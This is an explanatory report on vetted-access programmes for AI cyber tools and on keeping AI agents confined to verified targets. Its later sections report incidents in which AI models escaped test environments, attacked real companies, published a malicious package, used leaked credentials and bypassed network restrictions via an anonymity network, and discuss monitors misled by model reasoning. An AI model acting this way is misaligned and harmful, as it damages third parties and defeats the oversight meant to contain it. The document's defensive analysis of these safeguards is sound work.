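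The argument about honest users is sound if the provider's other refusals stay the same. But the provider might start refusing more, because it has less reason to worry about refusing everybody else once it can send professionals to a special programme. The argument about safety is weaker, because any attacker who passes the check gets help that the provider used to refuse to everyone. The programme therefore adds some risk even if very few attackers pass.

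Wybitul is more cautious about requiring proof for knowledge that models now provide freely, since this would inconvenience honest users. He estimates that checking every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Restricting security knowledge would probably inconvenience more honest users, because looking for flaws in code is part of ordinary programming.

He acknowledges that some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that harmless work also needs, that some credentials may be too hard to obtain, and that the software will misclassify some answers. When he wrote, nobody had tested the proposed classification methods for this purpose.

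Security work also differs from his main example. A government certificate for handling dangerous pathogens gives its holder a kind of permission. A penetration tester's certificate is evidence of skill, but the tester still needs permission from the owner of each system.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic originally offered a single level of access in its Cyber Verification Program. Since October 2026, it has had three.

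| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Penetration tests, exploit development | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
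| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer because of demand | None |

An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying may have to show photo identification and take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs one recognised proof of its work. This can be an accreditation such as CREST or the UK's CHECK, full membership of FIRST (an association of incident response teams), or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for finding a flaw.

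Smaller firms with none of these can still qualify if they have a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year. A company's own testing team has to document the company's security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

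Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test that type of system and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access.

Some activities are off limits in every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and any request with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may also block some work that a tier allows.

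Approval covers only an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, plus independent bug bounty work and coordinated disclosure. To work for clients, the clinic's testing firm would therefore need a second approval, which takes about a week. The firm would have to operate the model itself and give the clinic only finished work that the firm's staff had reviewed. Anthropic is not yet accepting applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly.

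### OpenAI's Daybreak and Google's Fairwind

OpenAI's programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber. By April 2026, the company was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. In August, OpenAI split the programme into Daybreak Blue, for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response, and Daybreak Red, for exploit development and security testing.

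OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a check of business applicants by the identity verification company Persona, followed by OpenAI's own review of their suitability. Companies that want Red must ask their OpenAI account representative. Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for Blue.

Approval takes effect only once an administrator turns on access for particular users or projects. Employees who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through a ChatGPT account must then also turn it on themselves. This limits the looser safeguards to people who need them.

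OpenAI loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol for Blue users, but keeps the standard ones on its latest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. An independent researcher therefore can't apply for looser safeguards on those two models. Anthropic, by contrast, includes its Mythos models in Defense Access.

The clinic's testing firm would find it harder to get help from OpenAI. Members may test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorization, but OpenAI's onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services", so companies have to go through a separate partner programme for client work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies that may use the models in products and services for their customers.

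Google launched its equivalent, the Fairwind Program, in September. Flynn (2026) reported in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that the program had more than 650 partners and gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms. Partners received Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs flaws. Google has since offered Japanese agencies, banks and infrastructure operators early access to a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber (Telecompaper, *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools*).

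According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks each organisation's security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners may give access only to their internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams, and may not share or resell it. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, so this route doesn't suit a freelance tester.

### What OpenAI's completion rates measure

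OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results from an internal test of how often the company's models respond to requests for help with advanced security work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
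| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference here because it removes only the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI also trained the model itself to refuse such requests. The jump to 95% depends on giving users a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less.

The test covers the high-risk work that OpenAI reserves for Red, not the malware analysis and incident response that Blue is for, so it doesn't show that Blue is useless. Poireault (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, quotes Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio, who believes Blue closes the gap that left Hugging Face's responders without a leading model. He may be right, but the test's percentages can't confirm it.

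The 95% figure also doesn't measure how many defenders get the help they need. The test covers only users already admitted to Red, so it leaves out everyone whom OpenAI rejects or who never applies. It also counts responses whether or not they are correct. In OpenAI's own comparisons, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at finding vulnerabilities and writing reports on them, and at one difficult exploit test under standard limits. Red users therefore mainly gain a model that will attempt the work.

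A malicious user with a Red account would presumably get the same high completion rate, since the test compares models and access levels, not honest and dishonest users. The vetting therefore has to exclude attackers before they reach the model. The figures date from August and don't cover the newer model in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, released in November.

### Checked facts and promises about the target

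In May 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* said that before the company could widen access, it needed to be more confident about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting, and whether the work is authorized. Most of the published requirements concern only the user.

Providers check identity documents, business registrations and professional credentials. They also enforce some account security rules. For example, Anthropic's console won't activate Red Team Access until an administrator turns off API keys. Providers rely on applicants to attest to other security measures, such as background checks on employees.

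OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rely on applicants' word that they are authorized to test each target. OpenAI's rules forbid testing without permission or beyond what the permission covers, but companies don't have to list the domains they will test when they apply. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, members of the original programme had to accept a similar ban on unauthorized testing. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone approves each test, but this also relies on the applicant's word.

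Anthropic has one technical check of control. Customers who use Claude through a cloud company link their cloud account by running a command or creating a special role, which confirms that they administer the account. This establishes where they use Claude, but not which systems they may attack. Similarly, OpenAI's list of approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber controls where requests come from but doesn't restrict the targets of an attack.

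In an example OpenAI published, a user asked for help trying an exploit on a live website. The user named a domain but gave no evidence of permission to test it. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined and offered to check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for the attack and reported using it to break into a test service.

A provider could keep vetting users and let its partners' products check that users own their targets. Snyk, one of OpenAI's security partners, has a website scanner that includes a domain check. OpenAI describes Snyk's role as protecting the software supply chain, so the partnership isn't evidence that the scanner combines this check with OpenAI's vetting. But a company in Snyk's position could combine the two without changing the underlying model.

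### Stolen and shared accounts

A vetted account is attractive to steal because the thief gets looser safeguards without passing any check. Attackers already steal API keys to reach ordinary models. If a programme lets vetted users work on any target, someone who steals one of their accounts can do the same. An account restricted to one target, such as clinic.example, is less useful to steal.

The number of users matters as well. Suppose each account has a 1% chance of theft in a year, and thefts are independent. The chance that an organisation loses at least one account is then:

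1 − 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of accounts

If each account has a 1% chance of being compromised, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 22% with 25 accounts and about 53% with 75. The 1% is hypothetical, and a single break-in at the employer could expose many accounts together, but the increase in risk with each added account is a reason Anthropic might want fewer people in its more dangerous tiers.

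Providers have tightened account security accordingly. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with a physical security key, a small device, so a stolen password is not enough. Daybreak Red organisations must use single sign-on, which lets an employer manage its employees' access centrally. Anthropic will let Defense Access users have API keys that expire within seven days until 15 December, when it will end this option. These measures make theft harder, but they won't stop an intruder who controls an employee's computer while the employee is logged in.

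Sharing inside an approved organisation is harder to prevent. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user, including people Anthropic has not vetted individually. Anthropic is stricter about Red Team Access, allowing accounts only for members of the team named in the application.

The vetting can also go wrong. In 2026, OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected by the fault, and invited some users to apply again. It didn't say whether anyone had used the fault to gain access. Certificate authorities have also had to withdraw approvals that were based on a faulty check.

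### Vetted people who exceed their permission

A person can be who they claim to be and still do more than they are allowed to, as the police sergeant in *Van Buren* and the German freelancer in the Modern Solution case did. The Iowa testers were also real professionals, but the sheriff disputed their client's authority.

These cases show that a check on the person can succeed completely without establishing whether they have permission to test a system. None of the cases involved an AI access programme, so we can't tell from them how often members of such a programme break its rules.

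Wybitul expects simple identity checks to work mainly by deterrence. A user who knows that the provider has their passport details and a record of their requests has more to lose by attacking someone. This is an advantage over a domain check, which anyone can pass for their own site without giving a name. Deterrence is weaker against a state-sponsored group beyond the reach of the victim's police, or against someone using another person's identity.

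Requiring credentials makes deception harder but not impossible. An attacker as patient as Jia Tan, who planted the xz backdoor, could wait a year for a business registration to age and report a real flaw to earn a CVE credit. Most criminals would probably choose an easier route, so the requirement may still exclude many of them, but it gives the least protection against the attackers who can do the most damage.

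### Keeping records of the user's work

Wybitul warns that linking real identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks. In security work, the stored conversations can be dangerous in themselves, because a testing firm's might describe unfixed flaws in a dozen clients' systems, next to the names of the people who found them.

Anthropic generally requires data retention in its programme so that it can monitor for misuse. An organisation that already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme without retention, but only for internal work. The clinic's testing firm works for others, so it would apparently have to let Anthropic keep its conversations. The clinic should know this before it agrees to a test that might expose patients' records.

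OpenAI handles data retention separately from Daybreak approval. Companies that have arranged for OpenAI to keep no data can generally use GPT-6 Cyber through the API only if they also set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing.

Checking the target requires less personal information than checking who the user is, although it reveals to the provider which site the user wants to test. A provider that relies more on deterrence needs to know more about the user and keep that information longer.

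### Small firms and independent researchers

Vetting favours people whose work leaves a formal record. An accredited testing company can give Anthropic a link to a public register. A freelancer with ten years' experience but no accreditation or CVE credit would have to apply as a small firm, which requires two certified testers. Working alone, the freelancer could get Defense Access within days but not permission to use Claude for penetration tests.

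Wybitul points out that some certificates aren't available in every country, so a rule based on them could exclude legitimate researchers because of where they live. He suggests manual approval for these people while providers work with regional authorities. How well that works depends on how a provider handles mistakes. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. In August, OpenAI didn't allow retries or appeals after a failed verification, and its support staff couldn't tell applicants why they had failed.

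Google's programme started with a narrower group. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) reported in July that Google had published no selection criteria and that most organisations would not get the model. The Fairwind Program has since published some criteria, but it still prioritises large institutions. Other Google Cloud customers can use CodeMender with publicly available models.

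OpenAI has argued against limiting advanced security tools to a few selected organisations. TechInformed reports that OpenAI plans to reach more defenders through trusted intermediaries, such as security companies and industry bodies. OpenAI is also offering $1 billion in Daybreak credits, which would help defenders who can't afford the models but not those who can't pass the vetting.

An intermediary may be the most practical option for the clinic, which has no security team to put through a verification process. Anthropic advises organisations that rely on outside testers to let the testing firm apply. A target check would exclude different people, including bug bounty hunters with excellent records.

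### Using one check or both

For a firm with 40 clients, vetting is much less work than verifying 40 sites, because the firm applies once and nobody has to edit a client's DNS records. For a shop that wants to test its own website once a year, placing a token is quicker than documenting a security programme.

A provider could accept either proof or require both. In the earlier invented example, the target check passed 80% of the 950 honest users and 2% of the 50 malicious ones. Suppose identity vetting passes 70% of the honest users and 5% of the malicious ones, and that passing one check doesn't affect a user's chance of passing the other.

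| Rule | Honest users admitted | Malicious users admitted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Target check only | 760 | 1 |
| Identity vetting only | 665 | 2.5 |
| Either | 893 | 3.45 |
| Both | 532 | 0.05 |

Accepting either proof admits 133 more honest users than the target check alone, but also two or three more malicious ones. Those few extra attackers could do disproportionate harm, because vetting doesn't confine them to one site. Requiring both proofs keeps out nearly every attacker but also turns away 418 honest users. A provider might therefore accept either proof for moderate risks, such as scanning a website, and require both before its agent attacks a live system.

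The two checks also fail in different cases, so one can sometimes make up for the other.

| Case | Identity vetting | Target check |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger falsely claims to work for a security firm | Catches it, unless the documents are convincing forgeries | Catches it, unless the stranger controls the site |
| A thief uses a vetted firm's account | Misses it until monitoring detects the misuse | Catches it if each new test needs a fresh token |
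| An accredited tester attacks a site that no client owns | Misses it | Catches it |
| A former web developer still has the clinic's DNS password | Misses it if the developer has good credentials | Misses it |
| An intruder has taken over the clinic's web server | Catches it if the intruder has no vetted account | May miss it, especially if a file is enough |
| Someone uploads a copy of another company's code | May catch it through the person's record | Misses it |
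| The clinic's testing firm can't get a token placed | Admits the firm if it has the credentials | Wrongly turns it away |
| A small shop wants to test its own website | May wrongly turn it away | Admits it |
| A responder needs help with malware | Can admit the responder | Has no target to check |

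## Keeping an AI agent to the target that was verified

Identity vetting and a target check happen before the AI system starts work. If the system only writes a report, the provider can read the report before releasing it. But an agent that tests a live site chooses each step based on the result of the last one, and it may take more than a thousand steps with nobody watching. Passing the check beforehand doesn't keep those steps on the verified target.

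Suppose the clinic has placed a token to verify clinic.example, and the testing firm's agent finds a password in the site's settings. The password opens an account at the company that sends patients their text-message reminders. The check on clinic.example is still valid, but logging in would take the agent into a system whose owner hasn't agreed to a test. To prevent this, the provider needs a way to compare each action with the verified target before the agent takes it.

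### Where the limit can sit

The provider can leave the comparison to the model's judgement. The instructions name clinic.example, and the model works out that the text-message account is out of bounds. A model can also follow conditions that no list of addresses could express, such as testing the booking form without cancelling anyone's appointment. But its judgement depends on what the user has told it, what it reads on the systems it visits, and its own earlier reasoning. If any of this is false, the model may attack a stranger's system while describing the attack as permitted.

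Alternatively, the provider can run software outside the model that pauses each action and looks up its destination in the provider's list of verified targets. The lookup relies on the provider's records, so the model can't reason its way to a different answer. If the records list the wrong system, though, the lookup will approve every action against it. The provider also has to determine where each action really leads. That is fairly easy when the agent runs on the provider's own machines, but when it runs on the user's computer, the provider sees only what the user's software reports.

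The strictest option is a network rule, in which a firewall around the agent's machine blocks all traffic except to listed addresses, whatever the model has concluded. This protection depends on the person who wrote the list, and on the DNS if the list uses domain names. Omitting a needed address only makes part of the test fail, but including a stranger's address lets the agent attack that stranger. Firewalls can also have flaws, and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had first escaped from an isolated test environment.

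Only whoever runs the agent's machine can impose a network rule. A company that hosts the whole test can impose one, but a provider whose model works inside a coding tool on a user's laptop can't rely on one, because the user can switch it off.

### Claude models that left their exercises

Tests in 2026 showed that the model's own judgement can be unreliable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises. The instructions didn't specify which systems Claude could attack, and they described a simulation without internet access, although a misconfiguration had left the internet open. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had switched off the classifiers that normally screen security work.

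In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against the intended system without finding what it was looking for. It then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. The model noted in its reasoning that the website was real, but it still downloaded users' records and deleted an account. The same mistake occurred with the same company in three other runs of the exercise.

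Anthropic replayed key moments of the attack and found that the model questioned ownership or authorization in only 1.5% of the replays. When researchers asked the model whether it was authorized, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's system, it answered every time that its actions were not permitted.

The researchers also changed the information given to the model. Opus 4.7 took some action against the company in 69% of the unmodified replays. Adding a registration record that showed a business several years old barely changed the rate, which was 67%. A banner on the company's system prohibiting access reduced it to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining actions were read-only. A note from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero. The model had already identified the company as real but had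 no reliable information about permission. A provider's lookup could supply that information by reporting that nobody had verified the company's domain.

Claude Mythos 5 alarmed Anthropic more. It published a malicious package, meant for the exercise's fictional company, on PyPI, the public repository of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security vendors that scan new packages for malware. Mythos 5 then used one vendor's leaked credentials to enter that vendor's database.

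Throughout the run, the model mostly described the internet as simulated, and it clearly labelled only about 1% of the evidence as coming from real systems. When Anthropic showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) suggested that the models arguably had good reason to think the systems were simulated. By September, Anthropic regretted having made such strong claims about what Claude believed, and described the model's reasoning as biased and its behaviour as reckless.

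A reminder of the scope worked only briefly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays where the last message told it to touch nothing outside the task, but in only 40% where the same reminder came three turns earlier. An agent testing clinic.example may take hundreds of turns after reading its instructions, so a provider that relies on the model's judgement would have to repeat the scope constantly.

In the other two incidents, the model had lost its target. An internal research model was partway through an exercise when the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched the neighbouring addresses, decided that the machines there were other contestants', and broke into some of them. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the stop was less encouraging than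 it had looked in July.

The remaining model, an early version of Opus 4.6, accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's machine and read someone's personal information.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Neither point offers much reassurance about verified penetration tests, where the user asks for an attack and the provider may have relaxed the classifiers to allow it.

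### The UK AI Security Institute's replay

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise, using seven models. In ten of those runs, AISI counted a total of 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

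AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It hadn't told them to limit what they did online, and in some runs a faulty prompt suggested that the exercise had no solution within its intended limits.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which AISI published in October, examines what might have stopped the attack. During long tasks, agents periodically replace their full history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation.

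The attack rate didn't fall, and even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but knowing whose project it was did not restrain it during the task.

Adding a section that explicitly told Mythos 5 not to attack had a much larger effect, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues note that operators would normally put such a rule in the main instructions, where the model might follow it more reliably than in a summary. Still, an agent that ignored its scope in even 3% of tests would seriously endanger the neighbours of every site it tested.

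The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises, each with a stated target. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1% and Opus 5.5 in none. The later Claude models also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, which makes it hard to tell how much of their improvement is real. GPT-6 Astra might act differently on a real network, because its reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of its runs.

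Opus 5 did worse in Anthropic's own simulations, engaging in harmful behaviour about 30% of the time when the only solution lay outside the stated scope. The difference between 1% and 30% suggests that the rate depends heavily on the scenario, and a clinic can't know in advance which kind of scenario its website will present.

### What would have stopped each incident

The testers controlled the systems they meant the models to attack, so a target check before the first action would have correctly passed in all five cases. The table compares this check with two stronger measures.

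| Incident | Check before the first action | Repeated check of the same target | Only listed destinations allowed | What else was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 and the real company | Passes | Passes | Stops it | A stated scope, and a fictional name that no real company used |
| Mythos 5 and PyPI | Passes | Passes | Stops it if the rule covers every route to the internet | A stated scope and live monitoring |
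| Research model and the neighbouring machines | Passes | Stops it when the target shuts down | Stops it if the rule also covers the target's own traffic | An easy way to give up |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Passes | Stops it when the target becomes unreachable | Stops it if the rule also covers the target's own traffic | A command for giving up that worked |
| Mythos 5 at AISI | Passes | Passes | Stops it if the rule separates downloading from posting | Explicit limits and live monitoring |

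An ownership check would have caught the Opus 4.7 mistake. If Irregular, which built the exercises, had needed to verify a public domain matching its fictional company's name, it would have found that the domain belonged to a real company.

The PyPI incident is harder to catch with a check on targets, because the model never selected the 15 systems that installed its package. A lookup that runs only when an agent starts attacking a new system would have had no target to check. The provider has to require permission before the agent publishes anything outside the verified target.

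Mythos 5's attack at AISI shows why a list of permitted websites may be too crude. Agents often need GitHub to download tools, so GitHub might well be on the list, and then the agent could also post there. AISI had some restrictions on the use of GitHub, but it blocked only known problems, so Mythos 5 was able to get around them through an anonymity network. Blocking everything by default would have closed that route.

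The research model and the early Opus 4.6 reached the internet through the exercise's own machines. A firewall around the agent alone would have let this traffic through, because it was going to a permitted target. In an exercise, the testers can restrict the target's connections too. If the target is the clinic's live server, the provider doesn't control those connections and has to ask the clinic or its hosting platform to restrict them.

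Giving up also deserves more attention in discussions of scope. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model did so in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

### What testers changed afterwards

Anthropic and AISI both paused some of their tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company now has a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers of its unreleased models to keep the internet off by default, to check before every test that the environment is isolated, and to confirm that the task can be solved.

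Anthropic also wants every prompt to state the permitted targets and actions, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If someone misconfigures the network, the instruction still applies, but a model relying on the now-false description may mistake the real internet for a simulation.

Testers are also supposed to run a live monitor that is given the scope. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning after the event, and it would have missed the PyPI incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on Mythos 5's reasoning. A provider's lookup could be misled just as easily if it relied on the model's explanation of why an action was in scope. The lookup should compare the action's actual destination with records that the model can't edit.

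AISI's old monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests, and was resuming most of them. Internet access is no longer standard in its security tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) argues in a post accompanying the October study that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

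The Australian government reached a similar view in November. *Securing AI testing environments* warns organisations not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and advises them to rehearse an emergency shutdown.

These measures are for laboratories, which can run an exercise with no internet connection. A test of clinic.example needs at least one outside connection, so its safety depends on how precisely the provider can specify which connections are allowed.

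### When a domain or server changes hands

The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. If the provider checks a target only at the start, the result could be more than a day old while the agent is still attacking.

A domain can change owners in that time, but domains probably change servers more often. Suppose the clinic moves its website to a new hosting company on the second day of the test. If the firewall lists the old server's address, the agent will keep attacking that address after the old host has given it to another customer. If the firewall follows the domain name, the agent will switch to the new server, and the new host may not allow tests. The safest response is for the agent to pause when either the name or the address changes, and to continue only after a new check.

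Anthropic requires its testers to verify the environment before every run, which is a reasonable minimum. *Securing AI testing environments* recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly, and a provider could apply the same idea to permission. For example, the agent's permission to attack clinic.example might expire every hour unless the check passed again.

This would interrupt some legitimate tests. Many websites use delivery networks that spread their traffic over a changing set of servers, so a site's address may change several times a day for harmless reasons. Checking for the same token every hour takes little effort but gives no new proof of control. Requiring a new token every hour would give that proof, but somebody at the clinic or its contractor would have to place each one, possibly overnight. A provider could ask for a new token once a day and use the hourly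 checks to detect address changes and withdrawn permission.

### Other companies' services behind the site

Most websites depend on services that their owners don't run. The clinic's booking page might send card details to a payments company and phone numbers to the text-message company. If the agent submits 5,000 test bookings, the clinic's server might send 5,000 requests to each company. The agent would have connected only to clinic.example, so the firewall around it would not have blocked anything.

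The usual remedy is to test a staging copy that uses stand-ins for the outside services, and to block the copy's other outbound traffic. AWS's and Anthropic's customers would need their own engineers to set this up, since the provider doesn't run the clinic's servers. Anthropic now blocks outbound traffic by default on its own computing clusters, so the approach can work on a large scale, but a small clinic might have to pay its contractor for several days' work.

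A staging copy can also hide serious flaws. If the clinic's live site fails to confirm that the payments company approved a payment, testing with a stand-in for that company that approves every payment may not reveal the flaw. AISI faces the same problem, and says it wants controls that limit its agents while preserving the realism its tests need. The clinic could test the copy thoroughly, then let the agent make a few bookings on the live site while a person watches.

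Passwords need a separate rule, because a password found on the verified site may open an account elsewhere. Mythos 5 entered the security vendor's database this way. A provider could let the agent report any credentials it finds but not use them outside the listed systems. The clinic's staff would then have to check whether the password to its text-message account still worked, which they can do lawfully in a minute.

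### Neighbours on a shared server

Several sites on the clinic's shared platform may have the same IP address, and a firewall that checks only addresses would let the agent reach all of them. The provider therefore also has to check the site name in each request.

Site names do little to keep the agent on its target once it has broken into the server, because it may then be able to read other customers' files without making another network request. A human penetration tester would normally stop and call the client at this point, and an agent should do the same. The client may then need to call the platform.

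Asking a person to approve every action would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Mythos 5's PyPI run included about 1,880 actions, which would take 31 hours to approve at one minute each. A provider could require approval only for steps that cross a boundary, such as logging in to a new machine, using a password the agent has found or changing data. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), recommends giving agents more autonomy only as confidence in them grows, so a new product might start with frequent approvals and reduce them later. Even then, the test would stall whenever the approver was asleep, and people who see too many requests tend to approve them without reading.

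ASD also recommends comprehensive logs. Logs can't prevent an agent from entering a neighbour's site, but without them the neighbour may never find out. When Anthropic announced its first three incidents, it had made contact with two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A provider with full logs could tell the platform exactly which files the agent had opened. Like stored conversations, though, the logs would be dangerous if they leaked.

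### Subdomains covered automatically

AWS automatically covers subdomains, which saves work for a customer with many servers but would let the agent attack the payments company at pay.clinic.example. An old subdomain may be worse. If the clinic once used promo.clinic.example for an advertising campaign and never deleted the DNS record, the name may still point to a rented server that another business now uses.

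The provider can avoid both problems by allowing only exact names that the customer has listed and verified. This would add little work for the clinic, which has perhaps five subdomains, but a hospital group with 300 would need 300 checks. It would also leave out subdomains that the customer has forgotten, which are among the most worth testing because attackers look for sites that nobody maintains.

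A compromise is to let the agent search for subdomains without attacking them. The provider could group the results by hosting company and automatically approve those on servers the customer has already verified. For the rest, it would ask the customer to place a file on the server. The clinic would get a list of its subdomains, including the campaign site, and could delete the old record before anyone tested the site.
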